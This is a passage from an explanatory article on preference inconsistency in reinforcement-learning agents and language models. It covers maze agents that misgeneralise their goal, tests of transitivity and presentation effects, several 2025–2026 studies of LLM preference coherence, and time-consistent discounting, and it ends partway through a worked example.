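# Inconsistent Preferences and Salience-Driven Choice in Agents Trained by Reward

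## Learning from reward and what consistent choice means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The designer writes the scoring rule, but the agent develops its habits of choice during training, and these may not match the rule. For example, an agent may choose A over B in one situation and B over A in another, although A and B earn the same scores in both.

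A maze-running agent shows this on a small scale. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of the maze. For *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues ran the same network, with no further training, in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and the path forked between the cheese and the corner. The network went to the cheese in roughly seven out of ten mazes, but in others it headed for the corner instead.

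### The learning loop

Training is a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment (in the maze, a picture of the walls, the cheese and the agent itself). It chooses an action using its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained their own maze agents for three million steps in each stage.

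The quantity to maximise is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. An agent's discount function is the weight it gives to a reward as a function of delay, in this case γ raised to the number of steps of delay. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting therefore favours short routes. It also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

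Many agents keep a running estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. This estimate is the action value, or Q-value. The best-known method, Q-learning, corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the earlier estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error each update removes. If the estimate is 0.5, α is 0.1, and the action ends the episode with a reward of 1, then the error is 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.55. Value spreads backwards from the cheese, because the square next to it gains value first and squares further off gain value from their neighbours only on later visits.

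Estimates alone do not settle behaviour; the agent also needs a rule for choosing. A common one is the softmax, or Boltzmann, rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is the temperature. When τ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimate; at high temperatures it chooses almost evenly. The main alternative, the ε-greedy rule, takes the action with the highest estimate except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it picks at random. *Reinforcement Learning* compares the two rules with τ = 1 and ε = 0.1. With estimates of 4 and 6, softmax picks the second action 88% of the time, and with 4.9 and 5.1 only 55%. The ε-greedy rule picks it 95% of the time in both cases. How steady an agent looks therefore depends partly on its choice rule. If the estimates drift from 4.9 and 5.1 to 5.05 and 4.95, the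 probability of the first action rises from 45% to 52% under softmax and from 5% to 95% under ε-greedy.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After an action, the algorithm compares the return with a baseline, such as the average return so far. It then shifts the network's weights to make the action more probable in that situation if the return was higher than the baseline, and less probable if it was lower. A bigger difference produces a bigger shift. The scores inside such a policy need not be estimates of reward, since adding 1,000 to every action's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Actor-critic methods combine both approaches, using an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the values that serve as the baseline.

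An agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes. If it settles early on a decent route and never leaves it, it cannot discover a better one, so designers build in some randomness, known as exploration. Exploration is harder when the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes in few states or on few attempts and most experience carries no signal. In Brown and Young's 8-by-8 mazes, the agent receives +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. Because the penalty is the same everywhere, the agent can learn where the reward is only by reaching it. An agent that wanders for the full 200 steps without reaching the goal receives a total of −20 and learns nothing about which object to approach.

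A table with one Q-value per state and action works for small problems. Brown and Young's agents see images of 128 by 128 pixels, which have too many possible versions to list in a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network has far fewer weights than there are possible states, so states share weights, and an update in one state changes the outputs in many others.

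In a toy example of this effect, an object's value is the sum of one weight for its colour and one for its shape, with all weights starting at zero, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a red cross. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 to the weight for "red" and 0.1 to the weight for "cross". A blue cross and a red ring, neither of which the agent has met, now each have a value of 0.1, so the reward has not determined which of them the agent prefers. Such spillover matters most out of distribution, in situations unlike those of training. Brown and Young point out that training on one goal object at a time does not constrain what the agent does when it meets two unfamiliar ones.

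A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, in a stage called pretraining that uses no reward. Developers usually then fine-tune it on example answers before turning to reinforcement learning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the language model trains against its scores. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes OpenAI's InstructGPT as the foundational case of learning from human feedback and DeepSeek R1 as a case of learning from verifiable rewards at scale. *RLHF Deciphered*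 (2024) explains that policy-gradient methods suit this setting because they train policies that choose at random from a distribution, which is also how language models commonly generate text. Because pretraining uses no reward, an inconsistent choice by a language model may come entirely from the pretraining text.

### Three things called a preference

Writers on trained agents use "preference" for the reward function, for the agent's value estimates, and for its choice tendencies. The reward function is part of the training set-up and ranks outcomes by how much reward they give. The value estimates are numbers inside the agent. Choice tendencies are how often the agent chooses each option, which an observer can count.

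A choice between two levers shows that an agent's reward function, value estimates and policy need not favour the same option. Lever A gives a reward of 1 on half of all pulls, and lever B gives 0.4 every time, so A is better on average, by 0.5 to 0.4. An agent starts with estimates of zero and a learning rate of 0.5, pulls each lever twice, and happens to get nothing from A. Its estimate for A stays at 0 while its estimate for B rises to 0.2 and then 0.3, so its value estimates favour B. Suppose also that the agent is an actor-critic, whose policy is separate from its value estimates, and that the better lever was usually on the left in earlier training. The policy still pulls the left-hand lever nine times in ten, so whether the agent chooses A or B depends mostly on which one is on the left.

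An agent's reward code, its critic and its choices can each indicate a different preference, even when all three are read correctly. Most experiments on trained agents count choices. Brown and Young place each agent in 100 mazes for every pair of objects and record how often it reaches each object first. This measures a revealed preference, which is a tendency to choose one option over another, inferred from behaviour. Language models can also have a stated preference, which is the model's answer when someone asks which of two described outcomes it prefers. That answer is itself an output of the policy, and it may differ from what the model does when it faces the choice.

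### Four demands of consistency

Coherence is the degree to which one ranking, or one utility function, can reproduce an agent's choices. This kind of consistency does not depend on whether the agent pursues what its designer intended. For example, an agent that walked to the empty corner in every maze would be perfectly consistent but useless for finding cheese. A preference reversal is a switch from choosing A over B to choosing B over A when something changes that should not matter to the comparison. Four requirements specify most of the changes that should not matter.

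Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that chooses partly at random will sometimes break this rule by chance, so Brown and Young use a version for probabilities. Each object gets a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other through the logistic function, the two-option case of softmax. With a difference of 1, the agent chooses the higher-scoring object 73% of the time. If it chooses crosses over rings at that rate and rings over diamonds at the same rate, it should choose crosses over diamonds about 88% of the time. This version is stricter than ordinary transitivity because it constrains the size of each preference as well as its direction.

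Independence from irrelevant options requires that an agent that picks an apple over an orange not switch to the orange because a pear is added. A softmax agent with fixed action values always satisfies this condition. Its odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their values, and adding a third option lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. If a softmax agent violates the condition, its action values must have changed with the menu, either during learning or when it computed them for the current choice.

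Stability over time requires that the passage of time alone not reverse a ranking. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such a reversal. Many people would take $1 million now over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. The discounting formula above rules this out because delaying both rewards by a year multiplies their values by the same factor, so the larger one stays larger. Fedus and colleagues credit Strotz (1955) with proving that only exponential discounting guarantees this consistency. Hyperbolic discounting allows the switch because value falls steeply at first and slowly later. An agent that changes its choice because it has learned something new about the rewards still meets the stability requirement.

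Finally, the choice should not depend on how the options are presented. If a language model prefers summarising a poem to debugging a script, it should still choose the poem when the question mentions the script first. The agent with two levers fails this test because its choice depends on which side a lever is on.

### Noise, reversal and salience

A softmax agent with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 takes the worse action 45% of the time. It will often choose differently on two occasions even though its tendencies haven't changed. This is random error, and it averages out over repeated trials. In a systematic reversal, the action the agent is more likely to choose changes with some condition. Pooling the data can hide this. An agent that chooses A 80% of the time in small rooms and 20% of the time in large ones will choose A half the time overall if it sees equal numbers of each. The pattern shows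 up only if room size is recorded, and using that record to predict the agent's choices raises accuracy from 50% to 80%.

Mini and colleagues applied this reasoning to the cheese mazes. Guessing "cheese" for every maze was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back from the fitting. It used three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The switching was therefore at least partly systematic, although the remaining errors could reflect chance or features the model left out.

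Whether it also counts as a reversal depends on which factors should affect the agent's choice. An agent that valued both the cheese and the corner could sensibly turn away from the cheese as the walk to it grew longer, because discounting reduces the value of a distant reward. But the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still predicted the agent's behaviour after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. That distance ignores walls and does not affect the return, so this part of the pattern is hard to justify as a trade-off.

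Salience is one possible explanation for such patterns. It is how strongly a feature or option draws learning or choice, apart from the reward it predicts. The word covers two effects.

Salience in learning concerns which features gain value during training. In the red-cross calculation, suppose that the network responds twice as strongly to shape as to colour. The same update then adds 0.1 to the weight for "red" and 0.2 to the weight for "cross". The stronger response also doubles the effect of the shape weight, so a blue cross has a value of 0.4 and a red ring has a value of 0.1. Further training on red crosses keeps this ratio and stops when the two values add up to 1, with 0.8 from shape and 0.2 from colour, even though both features predict the reward equally well. Brown and Young use "salient" in this sense when they report that some features are "more salient in learning than others",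 with shape generally outweighing colour.

Salience in presentation acts at the moment of choice, through an option's position, wording or place in a list. An experimenter can detect it by swapping the options and changing nothing else. A preference for crosses learned in training remains after the swap, because it is stored in the agent's weights.

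## Measuring inconsistency in an agent's choices

Swapping two options shows whether position affects one choice. To learn whether all of an agent's choices fit one ranking, researchers offer it many pairs of options, estimate how often it picks each option in a pair, and check whether a single score per option predicts those frequencies. The procedure works for both a maze agent that walks to one of two objects and a language model that answers "A" or "B".

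### From paired choices to scores

The researcher starts by choosing a list of options. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked language models which of two US cities has the larger population. They skipped any city whose population was within 3,000 of the previous one on their list, because differences that small are within the error of the census estimates. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 1,225 for 50 options to 124,750 for 500.

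When the list of outcomes is long, researchers ask the agent to compare only some of the pairs. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Its program started with random pairs and used the agent's choices to give each outcome a provisional score. It then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and had been compared few times so far. The agent's choice between outcomes with very different scores is predictable, so asking for it adds little information.

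Each pair needs repeated trials. After n independent trials, the standard error of an estimated choice rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points after ten trials and 5 points after a hundred. The agent's choices must also be able to vary between trials. A language model set to temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so twenty repeats provide little more information than one.

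Half of the trials should list A first and half should list B first. With this counterbalancing, a model that always picks the first option will choose each option 50% of the time. Chawla and colleagues also used four wordings of the instructions and labelled the options with random letters. In a maze, the researcher instead varies the layout and the objects' positions.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models chose by position when they had no clear favourite. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice, and support this with their finding that scores predict held-out choices better after averaging over both orders. But a model that picks by position still fails the requirement that presentation should not matter, and averaging hides this failure before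 coherence is measured. Averaging also does not remove the effects of defaults and nudges.

The next step is to fit one score per option. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is the two-option softmax (Boltzmann) rule that Brown and Young use:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. A fitting program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers usually make the scores add up to zero. With fifty options, 49 free scores must account for 1,225 choice rates, one for each pair.

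Finally, the researcher hides some pairs, fits the scores to the rest, and uses the scores to predict the choices in the hidden pairs, as Brown and Young do for their maze agents. Hiding whole pairs is important because, if the researcher hid only some trials of each pair, a program could predict them by memorising that pair's choice rate, without any ranking.

### Telling noise from contradiction

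Scores also limit how three choice rates can relate to each other. Suppose that the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference between their scores. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then neither s_A − s_B nor s_B − s_C is negative. Their sum, s_A − s_C, is at least as large as either of them. This gives a rule called strong stochastic transitivity:

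if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)]

The rule holds for any rising curve, whereas the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve determines the exact value of P(A over C). Weak stochastic transitivity only requires that A beat C at least half the time, which rules out cycles among the majority choices.

An apparent cycle can come from noise alone. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A has a 52.5% chance of being chosen over B, B has the same chance against C, and A has a 55% chance against C. A researcher offers each pair ten times and finds that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 6 to 4. An agent with these scores will produce a cycle in which the winner of each pair is chosen at least six times in about one experiment in ten.

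A goodness-of-fit test also gives no evidence against a single ranking. Because the three results are symmetrical, the best-fitting scores are equal and predict a 5 to 5 split for every pair. Summing (observed − expected)²/expected over the six counts gives 1.2. With three choice rates and two free scores, this sum would exceed 3.84 by chance in 5% of experiments, so 1.2 is not unusual.

Now suppose the researcher offers each pair 1,000 times and the rates stay the same, at 600 to 400. The best-fitting scores are still equal, so they predict 500 to 500, and the sum is 120. Noise cannot plausibly explain a sum this large. No other scores can explain the choices either, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

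Held-out accuracy can stay high despite such contradictions. Suppose an agent ranks ten options and always picks the higher-ranked one, except that it always picks the bottom option over the top one. The ranking correctly predicts 44 of the 45 pairs, or 98%. But the top and bottom options form a cycle with each of the eight options between them, so 8 of the 120 possible triples are cyclic. More trials will not remove these cycles, and scores fitted to the other pairs will assign a high probability to the wrong winner when the top and bottom options are compared.

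Accuracy can even be perfect if researchers count only which option wins more often. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The ranking A, B, C gets all three winners right, but strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model requires about 99%.

### Four tests on language models

Mazeika and colleagues gave their 500 outcomes to 23 language models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They asked most prompts ten times at temperature 1, in both orders. Instead of Bradley–Terry they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ:

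P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models. The share of cyclic triples fell below 1% in the largest, compared with the 25% expected from an agent that flipped a coin once for each pair.

Larger models were also more decisive, giving the same answer when a question was repeated or its options were reordered. A decisive model produces fewer cycles by chance, so part of the fall in cycles may reflect lower noise rather than a better-ordered ranking. Lower noise is a weaker explanation for the rise in held-out accuracy, because decisive but arbitrary choices would be unpredictable. Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery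 was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. All of these results are based on the models' stated preferences.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether any single ranking, with any rising curve, could produce a model's choices. They gave seven open-weight models (7 to 35 billion parameters) every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and jokes by funniness, and chose whom a runaway car should sacrifice in moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine collection.

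For each triple of items, they measured how far P(A over C) fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, and averaged the shortfalls. Some shortfall arises by chance in any finite sample. To estimate how much, they fitted a rising curve that predicts each choice rate from the gap between two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The average win rates approximate the items' unknown scores, which they justify for scores that lie close together.

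The real shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with the wording and order fixed, so pooling across prompts does not explain it. In that test, the typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With enough data, even a tiny departure from a single ranking becomes statistically significant.

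For one set of three people, the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, form a full cycle. The model sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favours sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose an agent draws one of three rankings at random for each choice: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. A comes before B in two of the three, B before C in two, and C before A in two. Each option therefore beats the next 67% of the time, which makes a cycle. Their model gives each ranking k a weight π_k and a probability α_k of choosing by coin flip:

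P(A over B) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(s_Ak − s_Bk)]

With up to five rankings, this mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and it improved most on the single ranking for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Differences between the rankings can reflect confused knowledge rather than conflicting values, as they did for city populations. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities and the dominant one put it 41st, while Denver is actually the 19th largest US city.

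The better prediction does not prove that the model contains such rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could produce the same pattern, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings. A model could also choose in cycles without switching between rankings if it weighs age in one pair and profession in another.

A different approach is to vary one outcome and check whether the agent's choices change accordingly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) started from the outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write weaker and stronger versions of each, forming a ladder of seven tiers from least to most desirable. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the tiers, and 100 ladders passed. The researchers compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, using 20 trials per pair at temperature 0.

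This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven tiers of one ladder beat one fixed statement. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a model that prefers A to B, and a better version of A to A, should choose the better version over B at least as often as it chose A, so the curve should never fall. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve strictly monotone if it has no dips. The share of strictly monotone curves averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%.

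When models chose between two tiers of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Tier also helped to predict held-out choices. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a fitted model ranks a trial where the ladder statement won above one where it lost, averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when the tier labels were shuffled. The fitted models therefore predicted choices well despite many dips, much as in the ten-option example.

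Ajayi and colleagues also compared the same models with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. The share of strictly monotone curves changed as follows:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
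| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, so performance did not improve steadily with size.

Strict monotonicity is a flawed measure because it ignores both chance and the size of a dip. If the true rates for two neighbouring tiers are 50% and 55%, then in 20 independent trials each, the higher tier will win fewer times in about 32% of experiments. Temperature 0 makes such chance reversals rarer, but the test still counts a dip of one trial in twenty as a complete failure.

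Flat curves pass, however, so a model that always rejects a ladder's statements, whatever the tier, gets full marks. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but a separate trend test found a reliable rise in only 58.0% of its curves. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without a reliable rise, so part of its lead may come from insensitivity to the tiers.

The remaining test concerns amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much one offer's price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another offer.

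The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model's answers put the most a traveller would pay at $400 for flight A and $450 for flight B. If the tickets cost $300 and $420, A leaves the traveller $100 better off and B only $30. B would have to become $70 cheaper to match A, so the model's answer to the question about the price change should be −70. If it is −20, the two kinds of answer disagree by $50. This calculation assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, but doesn't depend on which features of a flight matter.

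Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times, and divided the questions into nine groups by type of purchase and description of the person. For each group, they found the item values that best fitted all the answers. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted the answers in any of the nine groups to within sampling error. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set of values fitted in four of the groups. The typical remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different design.

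Answers to the two kinds of question reliably disagreed in 42–88% of the direct checks, depending on the model, and reliably favoured opposite offers in 2–13% of the comparisons. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, so some of the disagreement may come from trouble with the unfamiliar question about a price change. A second check avoids this problem by using only that question. The change from A to B should equal the change from A to a third offer plus the change from that offer to B. Disagreements in this check were generally smaller, and reliable reversals were rare.

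### Why the results differ

Mazeika and colleagues report few cycles, and Chawla and colleagues report violations almost everywhere. The two teams tested different requirements, which explains much of this conflict. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time, its choices violate strong stochastic transitivity but don't form a cycle.

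The two teams also made different assumptions about noise. Chawla and colleagues state that their test covers all random-utility models, including Thurstone's. In these models, an agent adds random noise to each option's score and then compares the results. But the test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every option, whereas Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance.

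Suppose, for example, that options A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, with noise variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The Thurstonian formula then gives 84% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 69% for A over C. The last figure is well below 84%, even though each option has a fixed average utility. The violations that Chawla and colleagues found therefore do not, by themselves, rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. A true cycle would, because under the formula the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. The triple with the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a cycle, but the average shortfall does not measure how common cycles are.

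The two studies also used different options and models. Mazeika and colleagues included options as different as kayaks and asteroid impacts, and many such pairs are easy to rank. Chawla and colleagues compared items of one kind, which leaves more pairs that are hard to rank. They also tested no model larger than 35 billion parameters, whereas Mazeika and colleagues included Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

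The disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. Ajayi and colleagues used the same question wording and drew on the same outcomes as Mazeika and colleagues, yet larger models were not consistently better. Llama 3.1 8B produced more monotone curves (60.0%) than GPT-5.4 in either mode. This may be partly because their measure penalises tiny dips and rewards flat curves. Their evidence on size within one family also comes from just three GPT-5.4 models, which may differ in training as well as size.

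Chawla and colleagues' data show no steady benefit from scale either. On the moral dilemmas, the excess violation was smaller in Gemma 4 31B than in Gemma 3 12B (3.3 versus 8.6 percentage points), but larger in Qwen 3.6 35B than in Qwen 2.5 14B (8.6 versus 3.9). Larger models do seem to rank very different outcomes more predictably, but the same may not hold for close alternatives or small changes in a single outcome.

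Ford and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because amounts of money must meet more conditions than a ranking to be consistent. A model could rank every flight consistently and still give price differences that do not add up. The reversals between question types are more serious because they change which offer a program would choose.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people violate transitivity mostly when choosing between options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations are rare once researchers account for noise. None of the four teams trained the same model with and without reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how much of the inconsistency comes from reward.

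### Random rewards as a yardstick

Researchers who study an agent in a small environment can examine its whole policy instead of a list of paired choices. Defining a coherent policy as one that is optimal for some reward function would include every policy. For any policy, one can write a reward function that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Every policy is also optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

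The same problem arises with paired choices. If "A when B is the alternative" and "A when C is the alternative" can have separate values, then any set of choices fits some ranking. An agent can fail a test of coherence only if the test limits what can be assigned a value.

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), by Dylan Xu and Richard Ngo, proposes a measure that avoids this problem. Xu and Ngo ask how likely one is to get a given policy by drawing a reward function at random and then picking a policy that is optimal for it, rather than whether some reward function fits the policy. They compare this with the probability of drawing the same policy at random from all possible policies. A policy is coherent to the extent that the first probability exceeds the second.

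For example, an agent in a corridor of three cells can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. After each step, it receives the reward of the cell it is in. With two actions in each of three cells, there are eight policies, so each has a probability of 1/8 of being picked at random.

Now suppose the three rewards are drawn independently from the same range, and the discount factor is so close to 1 that only long-run reward matters. Each cell has the highest reward a third of the time. If it is the left cell, the best policy is to go left everywhere, and if it is the right cell, to go right everywhere. If it is the middle cell, the agent cannot stay there, so it should step back and forth between the middle and whichever end has the higher reward. This gives two policies, one for each end, and each is optimal with probability 1/6.

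Going left everywhere and going right everywhere are therefore each 2.7 times as likely under random rewards as under random choice of policy (1/3 against 1/8). The ratio is 1.3 for each of the back-and-forth policies and at or near zero for the other four. One of these four stays in the left cell if it starts there, but goes right from the middle cell and left from the right-hand cell. It is optimal only if all three cells give exactly the same reward, which random draws almost never produce. It would still count as coherent under the definition that requires a policy to be optimal for some reward function.

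The ratio depends on the distribution from which the researcher samples rewards. If the end cells give rewards between 0 and 1 and the middle cell gives rewards between 1 and 2, each back-and-forth policy is optimal half the time and its ratio rises to 4, while the ratio for going left everywhere falls to zero. A policy's coherence score therefore always depends on an assumption about which rewards are plausible.

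Computing the ratio directly also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 cells with two actions each allow more than a million policies. Xu and Ngo therefore trained a classifier to distinguish between policies generated from random rewards and policies drawn at random. If the classifier is given equal numbers of both and assigns a policy a well-calibrated probability p of having come from a random reward, then p/(1 − p) estimates the ratio.

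## Delayed rewards and choices that reverse with time

An agent's discount function determines whether its choices stay stable over time. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 50 now or 100 in three days. It discounts hyperbolically, so a reward r after t days is worth r/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the 100 is worth 100/4 = 25, so the agent takes the 50. If both rewards are delayed by another ten days, they are worth 50/11 = 4.5 and 100/14 = 7.1, and the agent prefers the 100.

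An exponential discounter makes the same choice in both cases:

| Discounting | 50 now | 100 in 3 days | 50 in 10 days | 100 in 13 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 50 | 25 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 50 | 72.9 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | 50 | 34.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Because the extra delay scales both exponential values equally, the agent may be patient or impatient, but it stays that way. (The difference between the two values does shrink, from 22.9 to 8.0 with γ = 0.9, so errors in the agent's estimates can more easily flip a choice between distant rewards.)

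Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day, a reward of 100 that arrives three days after a reward of 50 is worth 2(1 + d)/(4 + d) times as much as the 50, where d is the number of days until the 50 arrives. This ratio is 0.5 when d is zero, reaches 1 at two days, and approaches 2 for long delays. An agent that plans ten days ahead to wait for the 100 will therefore switch to the 50 when the 50 is less than two days away.

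### Which discount functions keep plans stable

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which discount functions never lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Their agent acts in discrete steps, and its discounting may change as it ages. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to a reward that arrives at step t. The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best at one step is still best at every later step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

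d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

In other words, the agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down together, but the ratios between them must not change.

For one half of the proof, multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every plan's value by that number, so the best plan stays the same. The other half uses an environment with only two plans, one paying r₁ at step t₁ and the other r₂ at step t₂, with the rewards set so that the agent is indifferent at step 1. If the ratio of the two weights is different at step k, the agent will then strictly prefer one of the plans. A tiny increase in the other plan's reward would make that plan better at step 1 without changing the later preference, so the agent would start on it and then switch. Consistency therefore requires the ratio of the weights for any two reward steps to stay the same as time passes.

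In most reinforcement learning, the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, t − k, where k is the current step and t is the step when the reward arrives. Each step that passes shortens every delay by one. For the agent to be time-consistent, this change must rescale all the weights equally, so each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor. This gives exponential discounting, which is Strotz's result in discrete time. Weights that depend on fixed dates can also be time-consistent. For example, an agent that values all rewards equally up to step 100 and ignores later ones is time-consistent because step 100 does not move.

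A horizon that moves with the agent can produce very bad behaviour. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent at step n can go up and collect a reward of n/(n + 1), after which it earns nothing more, or it can go right and wait. The agent counts rewards at the current step and the next one equally and ignores the rest. At step 1, going up gives 1/2, but waiting one step would give 2/3, so the agent waits. At step 2, it can get 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. Because it plans at every step to collect the reward at the next one, it never collects it. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 goes up at step 3 and collects 3/4.

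Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious failures seem rare in such programs, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this. They also prove that small inconsistencies do little harm, because the total difference between the weights at different steps limits how much the agent can lose, judged by its original weights. For instance, rounding errors in an exponential discount function cannot cause major reversals.

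### Planning against later choices

An agent that knows its discounting will change can take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game that controls one action and has its own discount weights. The agent uses backward induction, working out what the last player would do, then what the player before it would do given that, and so on back to the present.

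In their example, the agent at step 1 gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. It can go down for an immediate reward of 4, worth 2 × 4 = 8. Or it can go right for a reward of 1, then choose at step 2 between an immediate reward of 3 and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at step 3. By its step 1 weights, going right is worth 2 + 3 = 5 if it takes the immediate 3, and 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 if it waits.

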